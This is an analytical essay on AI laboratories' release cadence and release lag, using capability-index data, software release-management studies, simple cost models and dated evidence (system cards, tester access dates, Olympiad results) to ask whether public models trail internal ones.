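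Reasoning models appear to have brought both a jump in capability and a faster rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the performance of later models. On the three measures where progress had sped up, two separate lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

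The three measures lean heavily on maths and programming, where computers can mark the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models get five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on that setup, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Someone who uses AI for tasks that are hard to mark may see smaller steps than the index shows.

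In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), each beginning with a step up in usefulness. They test each era on different benchmarks, so their scores cannot measure the steps between eras. They attribute the flat stretch after GPT-4 to OpenAI's decision to make GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o cheaper and faster rather than smarter. A run of small capability steps can therefore mean that a company was working on something else.

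### Why reinforcement learning produces so many releasable models

A checkpoint from halfway through pretraining makes a worse product than a model from a run planned to be that short. Engineers plan in advance how the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, will fall over the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model halfway through a long run has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end at that point. The halfway model also can't yet hold a conversation reliably, because post-training has not begun.

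Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. Each round of problems changes the model a little, and every saved checkpoint can already do useful work. Engineers can test a checkpoint and prepare it for release while training continues. The company can also start a new round on the same base model whenever it has better problems or a better way to grade the answers.

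Epoch's table includes several models that companies updated under the same name:

| Model | Versions | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June, October 2024 | 130.0, 134.3 |
| GPT-4o | May, August, November 2024 | 128.8, 129.1, 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January, May 2025 | 139.7, 142.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March, May, June 2025 | 144.6, 143.0, 145.8 |

Cloutier and colleagues call the May version of R1 a checkpoint, but companies seldom explain how such versions are related, and some may come from fresh training. The changes in score range from a third of a point or less for GPT-4o to more than four points for Claude. Google's May version scored lower than its March version. The drop may be measurement error, or it may be real, since training a model for one kind of task can make it worse at another.

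A steady supply of usable checkpoints makes frequent small releases possible but not necessary. A developer could release six updates from the same training run, or just one. If it released each checkpoint as soon as it was good enough, it would be giving customers improvements as early as it could rather than rationing them.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The argument for smooth progress also depends on the rate staying roughly constant. The rate may change if AI models now do a growing share of the research.

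METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far. Globaia reads Anthropic's own version of the ECI as rising about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had doubled, though Infobae reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty.

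METR also gave reasons why the figure might be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Adding other companies' models reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times, according to Globaia. METR thought this lower figure might be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind its rivals in 2025 and was partly catching up.

A single large model can also look like a change in the rate of progress. In Epoch's September edition, Anthropic's public models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained about 22 a year, or 1.7 times as fast. Stopping twelve days earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, gives 16 a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from Claude Fable 5.

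As Mowshowitz argues, the unreleased models that METR included weaken the single-jump explanation, but they do not rule it out. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. They estimate that if one bigger training run caused the jump, the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times. Progress should settle at a steady pace after a one-time jump, but keep getting faster if there is a loop.

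Staff reports aren't enough to decide between them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and a person's speed is different from a company's. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the job would be only twice as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, uses this kind of bottleneck to argue that a large gain in coding speed can produce a much smaller gain in research speed, though some of his colleagues disagree.

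AI could speed up research substantially before it can do the whole job, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report on this point. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much. He defends the redactions in METR's report, saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

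Informed forecasters did not expect this. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Globaia reports that three months before METR's assessment, even the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of a pace as fast as METR found below 4%. If people who study the subject full time can be this wrong about the rate, a public series that runs above or below its trend for a few months is weak evidence about anyone's release strategy.

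### What remains a matter of choice

The technical record supports a range of rates of progress. The public frontier rose by about 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and 14 with reasoning models, and progress inside one laboratory may now be about twice as fast as before. The record also supports occasional jumps of around 6 points when a new method works, and a new base model with much more compute could plausibly produce a similar jump.

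Between jumps, the size of a step depends mostly on the interval between releases, which could be short. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At 29 points a year, models six weeks apart would differ by a little over three points on average, even if Anthropic had released each one the day its training ended.

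Outsiders should therefore expect small steps from frequent releases, and can't hold those steps alone against a laboratory. Evenly sized steps are more suspicious when separate evidence suggests a jump, such as a new method that rivals have already shown to work or a base model trained on a much larger cluster. If public scores still rise by two points at a time, the company may have split the gain across several releases, or the new model may have improved less than expected. Only the dates and scores of the company's internal checkpoints could show which happened.

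## Allowing for the release schedule

Software companies usually collect changes and release them together. Research on this practice helps to separate an AI laboratory's release schedule from its technical progress, although AI models differ from ordinary software in several ways.

### Releasing by feature or by date

A project with a feature-based release strategy releases a new version when a chosen set of features is ready. In a time-based strategy, managers set the date in advance, and unfinished work waits for the next version. If a developer releases on fixed dates, a small step between models may therefore mean only that an important piece of work wasn't ready in time.

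In *Time-Based Release Management in Free/Open Source (FOSS) Projects*, Fitzgerald and Michlmayr (2011) studied how large volunteer projects choose between these strategies. They interviewed developers and release managers from 20 projects, then did case studies of seven that had adopted or were adopting fixed release dates, including the Linux kernel, the GNOME desktop and the Debian operating system.

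Feature-based projects tended to run late because there was always another feature to add or bug to fix. Debian went up to three years between stable versions. When managers finally announced a freeze on new features, developers rushed to get their changes in, which delayed the release further. Meanwhile, the development version moved further ahead of the public one, and some companies that distributed the software copied changes back from the unreleased version rather than wait. Poor planning was enough to make the release lag grow.

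The projects that switched to fixed release dates chose very different intervals, from three months for OpenOffice.org to 15–18 months for Debian. Fitzgerald and Michlmayr selected only projects that were making this switch, and relied mainly on interviews. Their study explains why managers wanted the change, but it can't show how the same projects would have done without it.

With continuous delivery, developers always keep the software ready for release and can send out each change once it passes automated tests, so the step between two versions can be as small as one corrected line of code. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) reports 28 mentions of the practice in participants' accounts of how their projects release software.

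### What happened when Firefox sped up

In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a major version of its Firefox browser every six weeks instead of about once a year. *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) compared versions from before and after the change. It used crash reports for versions released in 2010 and 2011, along with bug reports and the history of the code.

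The version numbers changed meaning almost at once. Mozilla took 14 months to get from Firefox 3.6 to Firefox 4, then released nine major versions in the next 15 months. Most of the changes in the new versions were bug fixes, as in the minor releases under the old system. Someone who measured progress by major version numbers would have thought it had sped up dramatically.

Mozilla also introduced a staged rollout. Each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels, which had about 100,000, 1 million and 10 million users, before it reached the more than 100 million users of the main release. A new version came out every six weeks, but each was at least 18 weeks old when the public received it. A feature finished at a random point during the first stage would have waited about 15 weeks on average. An AI laboratory that releases a model every month could likewise have a release lag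 of several months.

Mozilla claimed that small, frequent releases improved quality. Khomh and colleagues found little difference on two of their three measures, crash-related bugs per day and crashes per day. But when the newer versions crashed, they typically did so after about 360 seconds of use, compared with 660 seconds for the older ones. A Mozilla engineer thought the likely reason was other changes made around the time of Firefox 4. Developers fixed bugs faster after the switch, but they fixed a smaller share of them and left more of the hard ones for later versions.

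Frequent releases do not guarantee that a particular improvement reaches users sooner. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined how long finished fixes to Firefox waited before release. Developers tended to prioritise the backlog under the older, slower schedule, and fixes from the current cycle under the rapid one. After the switch, a fix that missed its own cycle could therefore wait while newer work was released.

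### Where AI models differ from software

A checkpoint is like a software build, a working copy of a program that engineers make from the current code and test. But AI laboratories meet only some of the four conditions that Fitzgerald and Michlmayr identify for releasing on fixed dates.

Developers can release models frequently only if they complete enough work between releases and can distribute each model easily. AI laboratories meet both conditions. The measured frontier has been rising by more than a point a month, and a company that hosts its own model can replace it without asking customers to install anything.

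A release also must not depend on any one feature. This is easier for a model named something like GPT-5.4 than for one named GPT-6, because customers expect something special from a new generation.

The remaining condition is modular code, which is where AI models differ most from software. When a Firefox feature needed more work, Mozilla could disable it and ship the rest. A model's skills share the same weights, so engineers can't reliably remove a faulty or dangerous skill without affecting the others. They can train the model further, add safeguards or hold back the whole checkpoint, so a problem in one area can delay improvements in all the others.

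AI models are also harder to test than browsers, though browsers need a lot of testing too. Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues (2013) analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual test cases over 14 major Firefox releases, or about 22,000 runs per release. A browser test has a known correct result, and programmers can see which parts of the code they changed, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. This may be why Google's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the March version. Each new model needs fresh tests of its abilities and possible harms, including tests for abilities its predecessor lacked.

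Frequent releases also make work for customers. Khomh and colleagues describe complaints that businesses had too little time to adapt to Firefox's frequent updates. Mozilla responded with an extended support version, which it planned to maintain through nine ordinary releases. A business that builds a product on an AI model faces a similar problem, because the same instructions may produce different answers from the next model. The business has to repeat its tests and perhaps rewrite its instructions before switching.

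Anyone willing to run unfinished software could compare Firefox's test versions with the public release. An AI laboratory's early versions usually stay inside the company, so outsiders can measure the interval between releases but not the lag.

### The cheapest interval between releases

The expense of releasing a model can determine the size of the steps between models, as a simple example with invented costs illustrates. Suppose each release costs a laboratory a fixed amount *K* for testing, launch and customer support. Capability rises by *g* points a year, and each point the laboratory has developed but not released costs it *h* a year, mostly in lost sales.

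Just after a release, no finished capability is waiting. If the laboratory releases a model every *T* years, the unreleased gain grows from zero to *gT*, so on average it is *gT/2*. The total cost per year is

*K/T + hgT/2*

A longer interval spreads the fixed cost over more time but leaves more capability unsold. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T = √(2K/(hg))*

Retailers use the same formula, called the economic order quantity, to decide how much stock to order at a time.

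Let *g* be 15 points a year, close to the measured rate, and let *h* be $20 million. If each release costs $40 million, the cheapest interval is about 6.2 months and each step is 7.7 points. If the laboratory automates much of its testing and cuts the cost of a release to $10 million, the interval falls to 3.1 months and the step to 3.9 points, even though the rate of progress is still 15 points a year.

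The table adds two cases in which the pace of research changes instead.

| Case | Cost per release | Points a year | Interval (months) | Step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40m | 15 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Cheaper releases | $10m | 15 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Faster research | $40m | 30 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Slower research | $40m | 7.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 |

Slower research and cheaper releases both make the steps smaller, but slower research also lengthens the time between releases. In this model, smaller steps at shorter intervals suggest that the economics of releasing changed rather than that research slowed. We can't tell from the model which cost changed. If *h* rose to $80 million because customers had become quicker to switch to rivals, the interval would shorten by the same amount as it does when *K* falls to $10 million.

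This laboratory isn't trying to ration its progress, but it nearly always has a better model than the one it sells. In the starting case, its internal model is 7.7 points ahead of its public one just before each release. A leak about a much stronger internal model is therefore weak evidence of rationing if a launch is close.

Companies can also move release dates at little cost. In the starting case, waiting 50% longer than the cheapest interval raises the yearly cost by only 8%, from $155 million to $168 million. A company could therefore shift a launch to suit a conference or answer a rival, so one unusually long or short interval is weak evidence about technical progress.

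Two of the model's assumptions, one about cost and one about progress, are doubtful. The first is that every release costs the same, but testing may cost more when the new AI model is much more capable than the last. If the extra cost is proportional to the gain in capability, the best interval between releases stays the same, but if it rises faster than that, the best interval is shorter and the steps are smaller.

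It also assumes that releases do not affect research. *Closed source versus open source in a model of software bug dynamics* describes a formal model in which shorter intervals between releases speed up the removal of bugs, all else being equal. AI developers may also learn from users. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, for example, is to release successive systems so that it and society can learn from each one. More frequent releases would then raise *g* as well as shrink the steps.

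### Patches, pivots and silences

Companies mix small updates with occasional large changes, which a model with one kind of release can't explain. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) proposes a model with two kinds. A patch, such as a fine-tune or a price cut, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, is expensive and hard to reverse.

The company in Buhai's model has a technical and reputational position, *z*, that only it can observe. The position changes according to

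*dz = μ(z)dt + φ(z)dW*

Here *μ* is the average direction of change, *dW* is a random disturbance, and *φ* sets the size of the disturbances. The company pays for a patch if *z* falls to a lower limit and for a pivot if it rises to an upper limit. Each action moves *z* to a fixed target between the two limits.

The company also decides how often to publish performance and safety results, each of which gives outsiders a noisy measurement of *z*. Buyers adopt the product once their estimate of its position is high enough. The company briefly stops publishing close to either limit. Outsiders can see the pause and know the company's rule for it, so the lack of news does not surprise them. Buhai proves that with these pauses the company always acts exactly at the limits and never wavers between acting and waiting. This produces long quiet periods, bursts of patches and rarer pivots.

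The proof depends on strong assumptions. There is only one company, so no rival can force it to act. One number describes its whole position, and the public can observe its publication schedule in real time, though AI laboratories don't usually announce when they will stop publishing results. The position *z* always stays between two fixed limits, so it can't represent capability that keeps rising. The model covers when a company acts but not how fast the technology improves.

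Buhai does make five testable predictions and specifies what would count against each one:

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A company publishes fewer and less varied results just before a major release, then many at once | Publication stays level or rises before the release |
| Performance after releases clusters at two levels, one for patches and one for pivots | Performance forms a single cluster |
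| A company's debt does not affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse | Debt clearly changes the timing of those patches |
| Patches become more frequent after a major release, but not before it | Patches bunch equally before and after |
| Customer adoption jumps more sharply after a deeper silence | The depth of the silence makes no difference |

Buhai specified the statistical methods but did not collect the data or run the tests, and nobody else appears to have published any. Some of the predictions would also fit simpler explanations. A company may go quiet before a launch because its staff are busy, and release patches afterwards because millions of new users have found faults.

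Sorting releases into patches and pivots would also be difficult. Buhai classes fine-tunes as patches and new base models as pivots. DeepSeek's R1 would count as a patch because it shares V3's base model, so a test based on the technical label would misclassify one of the largest gains of the period.

### How often the laboratories release

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that if AI could improve itself even slightly, we should expect companies to ship models and products more often (Mollick, 2026). He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other laboratory.

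The day after Mollick's post, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked the claim against counts of major models released since early 2023. In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic released six, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Since early 2023, Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. DeepSeek's rate was steady, and Google's was flat until it rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026. SwiftAlerts concluded that the data fitted Mollick's pattern but could not establish its cause.

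SwiftAlerts says it leaves out point releases, but its examples of major models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The counts are small enough that adding or removing one or two models would change the order of the top three companies.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, used a broader rule and counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven laboratories between March 2023 and July 2026. Models launched by one company on the same day count once. Segreto checked the dates against the companies' own announcements, which are the primary source for any count of this kind. The average gap between releases at the two leading companies fell steeply:

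| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
| OpenAI | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |

This supports Mollick's claim about Anthropic and OpenAI. A much stricter rule, which counts only models that set a new ECI record, also supports the claim for OpenAI. After GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, OpenAI set three more records by late April 2026, an average of one every 44 days.

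The claim that no other laboratory was speeding up is weaker. Segreto finds that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026, but SwiftAlerts finds a burst of Google releases that same year. By November, Artificial Analysis was reporting that Google had sped up.

Both counts also include nothing from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, although *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (Axios, April 2026) reported a later launch. Neither count tests Mollick's claim about products, because both cover only models.

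A count of every variant gives a different ranking. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* lists 32 releases by OpenAI in 180 days, 18 by Google and 16 by Anthropic. Converting all three counts to annual rates shows how much depends on the rule, although the periods differ slightly:

| Count | What it includes | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | Major models, year to mid-2026 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
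| Segreto | Flagship models, 2026 to July | about 10 | about 13 | – |
| LMMarketCap | All listed variants, 180 days to late 2026 | about 65 | about 32 | about 37 |

The number of releases in Google's Gemini 4 line depends on the counting rule. Willison (2026) describes a line-up of Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon, to which Google added Neon in November 2026 in an announcement that left out Argon. Counting only major version numbers gives one release, while counting every variant gives four.

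Totals for the industry vary just as widely. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, which an automated system produced in answer to a user's question, counts 223 releases from ten laboratories between June 2018 and July 2026. GovAI's dataset has 375 from only four companies over almost the same period. Keenable's yearly count rises from 21 in 2023 to 84 in 2025, and Segreto's from 8 to 24. But only 27 of Keenable's 223 models, about one in eight, took the lead on benchmarks.

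Segreto calculates that if the trend continued, a new frontier model would appear every day by about 2029 across the whole industry, and by 2031 from Anthropic alone, but doubts that it will. Part of the recent increase came from laboratories no longer saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. The cost model is another reason for doubt. At 15 points a year and $20 million per unreleased point, daily releases would be the cheapest choice only if each one cost about $1,100, which would hardly pay for a serious safety test.

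More frequent releases are also poor evidence that AI is improving itself. SwiftAlerts argues that there is a loop in which each company's coding tools help its engineers build the next model. Such a loop could speed up progress, but a company can also release models twice as often without changing its research, by making each release cheaper.

At Anthropic, the available measures have risen by very different amounts. According to Fortune (2026), the company reported that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic released models four times as often in 2026 as in 2024, by Segreto's count. Its public models' rate of progress on the ECI rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

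Combining the higher estimate with Segreto's gaps gives a rough average for Anthropic's steps. At 13 points a year and 116 days between models, each step was worth about 4.1 points. At 22 points a year and 29 days between models, each was worth about 1.7. Progress was speeding up, but customers who judged the company by how much each model improved on the last would have thought progress was slowing.

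## Dating a capability inside the laboratory

Outsiders cannot observe a laboratory's release lag directly, so they have to infer it from scattered evidence of when the laboratory first had the capability.

Dating a capability starts with choosing one that someone can test, such as a score on a particular exam, and collecting every dated sign of it. Most signs give a latest possible date. If outside testers measured a skill on 10 July, the laboratory had it by then and may have had it long before. A few signs give an earliest possible date. The true date lies between the two, often in a range several months wide. Finding out whether releases are falling further behind research requires measuring the lag for several models, from the same starting point for each.

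### Where to start the clock

Counting from the end of pretraining gives the longest lag. Part of that lag is post-training rather than waiting.

First internal use comes later, once staff can do useful work with the model. It is the relevant date for judging whether a company has better tools than its customers. Companies seldom publish it, though outsiders know roughly when Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview.

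A model is ready for release when the company has a finished version that passes the company's own tests. Any delay after that isn't needed to finish or test the model, so a long one would be the best evidence that the company is deliberately releasing its progress in small steps. Outsiders can rarely establish when a model was ready.

For GPT-4, the lag before announcement was either months or days, depending on the starting point. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and testing, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI announced it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2023). But staff were still running adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, and the lag from those tests was four days.

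### Ranking the evidence

Dated records of a specific checkpoint deserve the most trust, especially when someone outside the company made them, while recollections and leaks deserve less. The table lists the kinds of evidence from most to least reliable.

| Evidence | What it can date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' reports | A particular checkpoint, often to the day | Access may start just before launch |
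| System cards | End of training, start of testing | The company chooses which dates to give |
| Court documents | Internal use and decisions | Rare, and often years late |
| Legally required reports | Internal use | The public may never see them |
| Research announcements | A particular result | The company chooses the result and the test conditions |
| Statements by named staff | Roughly when training took place | Vague, and staff have an interest in the answer |
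| Press reports from unnamed sources | The existence of a project | Readers cannot check them |
| Training-data cutoff | The earliest date pretraining could have ended | It may be many months too early |

Court documents can include sworn testimony and emails from the time, which makes them good evidence of internal use. But they exist only if someone sues, and they cover only what the parties are arguing about.

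Testers' reports are more common. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published dates on which outside testers got access to new models. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person spot-checked it, so the list is best used as a guide to the original documents. Each date gives a minimum lag:

| Model | Earliest dated outside access | Release | Minimum lag (days) |
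|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 70 |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 |

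A company can finish a model and give testers access late, so these figures do not show that recent lags were short. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, got its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to make a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

A research announcement can date a result precisely. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unfinished internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level maths problems. An early version solved two. As training continued, the model solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate, two of them only two days apart. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February 2026, so the capability existed by then in a model that was still in training.

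The announcement also shows the weaknesses of this kind of evidence. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising approach, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI first thought its answer to another problem was probably correct, then withdrew the claim after outside mathematicians examined it. A customer would need a model that could do such work reliably without that help.

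The training-data cutoff, the date of the newest text a model learned from, is weak evidence because developers may stop collecting text long before training ends. *GPT 4*, a page on the tracking site LifeArchitect, puts the end of GPT-4's training data at September 2021, eleven months before training finished. Treating the cutoff as the date the model was finished would give a release lag of eighteen months instead of seven. Developers can also add newer text in later training, and a model may give the wrong cutoff when asked. A reliable cutoff for the pretraining data can still rule out earlier dates, because pretraining cannot have ended before its newest text was written.

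### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after pretraining ended, but the version that customers received was finished later, so the delay in releasing it was shorter. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group that tested early versions, never had access to the final one, which OpenAI says could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model in November 2022, it had already pretrained a stronger model, though it may not yet have had a better product.

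Safety testing does not explain the whole delay either. OpenAI says it spent six months preparing the model partly because it was concerned about speeding up a race between laboratories. It also recruited forecasters to predict how the launch would affect that race, and they expected a further six-month delay to reduce the acceleration. OpenAI does not say how much of the original six months it would have needed for testing alone.

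The evidence about o1 is much weaker. In November 2023, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had made progress on a project called Q*, which some staff thought could be a breakthrough. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders treat Q* as an early form of o1 and conclude that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months.

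Reuters had not seen the staff letter described in its story, which the South China Morning Post published as *Before CEO Altman’s firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*. An OpenAI spokesperson did not comment on the story's accuracy. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023), a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

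That dispute is about the letter, and Q* may well have existed as described. But promising early results don't show that a model could already perform like o1-preview. If Altman's March 2024 remark about reasoning was candid, the finished capability was at most six months old at release. It was at least nine days old, because METR first had access to o1-preview on 3 September. Ten months is therefore the age of the project, and the capability was probably much newer when it was released.

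### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The evidence on when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained comes from a single remark. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in late January 2025, that Anthropic had conducted the training "9-12 months ago", which means between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. The lag between training and release was two to five months if Amodei meant the June model, and six to nine if he meant the October one.

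He probably meant the June model, because elsewhere in the essay he says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4. He does not say whether "training" includes post-training. If it does, most of the two to five months went to testing, preparation or waiting. If it means only pretraining, post-training took up some of that time.

Willison points out that Sonnet's answer when asked for its data cutoff is April 2024, the end of the period Amodei describes. He finds this surprising because data collection normally stops before training starts. If that answer is right, pretraining ended in April at the earliest, and the lag was close to two months. But a model's answer about itself is only weak evidence for two months rather than five.

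Amodei was trying to show how far DeepSeek lagged behind American laboratories, so he had a reason to stress Sonnet's age. His dates are still useful because he was in a position to know them, and his claim was specific enough for colleagues to spot an error.

### The 2025 Olympiad model

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three former medallists graded each proof independently, and the model's score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. In a thread quoted by Willison, Alexander Wei, whose team did the work, said OpenAI did not plan to release anything that good at maths for several months. Altman said "many months", according to a comment on Redwood Research's blog.

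The capability was probably new. Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a two-month sprint by three people. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said a public release was possible by the end of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that he later promised a much better version in the coming months and said that public releases need a lot of polish. His account fits a research system that was not yet a product, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

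OpenAI's model scored 83% on the Olympiad, while the public models tested for *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs AI models on new maths competitions, scored below 40%. However, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems OpenAI's model solved were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If so, the medal is poor evidence that OpenAI's unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones.

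By December 2025, DeepSeek was reporting gold-medal performance on the same Olympiad for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model that the public could use without waiting for OpenAI. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was an experimental variant that the company trained only on reasoning data. If DeepSeek's report is accurate, the capability became publicly available about five months after OpenAI's announcement.

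OpenAI's lag is harder to measure. Its public GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad in MathArena's tests, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). That contest also requires written proofs, but it is a different exam from the one the experimental model took, and MathArena used AI models to grade the answers. If the two results are comparable, OpenAI had released the capability by March 2026, at most eight months after it announced the experimental model.

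### What inside information is worth

Buck and Anders tried to quantify what AI company staff know that others don't. In the post, which gives Buck's views, he compared having all the private information that comes with a job at a frontier laboratory with having a crystal ball that showed him what he would otherwise learn over the next *n* months. He asked how large *n* would have to be for the two to help him equally in making AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months.

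He reached his estimate by judging how much more insiders know in three areas. He thought the most valuable inside knowledge was how companies train models to behave safely and how they deal with problems, followed by knowledge of new capabilities and then of algorithms. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar, but he did not run a proper survey.

The figure measures not the release lag but how useful information is to one safety researcher, who already hears rumours and talks to laboratory staff all the time. Someone who relied on public announcements would be further behind. An employee mostly learns the secrets of one company and has to wait for news of the others.

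Information about a model can also become public long before the model does. Anthropic published test results for Mythos about a month after staff began using it, when the company had no plans to release it.

On capabilities alone, Buck thought insiders were hardly ahead of outsiders, because companies were releasing models soon after training and testing them. He expected competition to shorten the delay further, unless one company pulled far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

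### How much a lag can explain

With a changing lag, the relation between the public and internal frontiers becomes

*P(t) = I(t − L(t))*

Differentiating gives the public rate of progress:

*P′(t) = I′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))*

Here *I′* is the internal rate, and *L′* (*k* in the earlier formula) is the number of months the lag grows each month.

Suppose a laboratory gains 15 points a year and its lag grows from two months to five over one year. At the start of January, the public has what the laboratory had at the start of November. A year later, the public has what the laboratory had at the start of August. In twelve months, the public has received nine months of progress, or 11.25 points.

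If the lag shrinks from ten months to 2.5 over two years, customers receive 31.5 months of progress in 24 months, and the public rate rises to about 19.7 points a year. The table shows how the unreleased stock, the gap between the internal and public frontiers, changes in each case.

| Lag | Period | Public points a year | Unreleased stock (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 5 months | 1 year | 15 | 6.25 throughout |
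| Grows from 2 to 5 months | 1 year | 11.25 | 2.5 to 6.25 |
| Shrinks from 10 to 2.5 months | 2 years | 19.7 | 12.5 to 3.1 |

Buck and Anders give the figures of ten months for o1 and 2.5 months for inside information today. If release lags had shrunk that fast, the measured public rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 would correspond to an internal rate of only 10.7. That is an extreme case, since the ten months are counted from a rumour about a project and the 2.5 months aren't a release lag. But shorter delays could still explain some of the recent speed-up in public progress.

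A laboratory could also release each model promptly but make it weaker. Suppose it starts taking five points off every model it sells. If its research advances 15 points a year, the public frontier stands still for four months while the research makes up the difference. The frontier then rises at 15 points a year again, in steps of the same size as before, but stays five points lower than it would have been.

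To keep the rate of public progress down, the laboratory would have to weaken each model more than the one before. If it released only 80% of its progress, public models would gain 12 points a year and its unreleased progress would grow by three points a year. After two years, the unreleased progress would have grown by six points, about the size of the jump from the first reasoning models.

The same arithmetic applies to any method of holding back. If *S* is the unreleased stock, then *P = I − S*, and the public rate is

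*P′ = I′ − S′*

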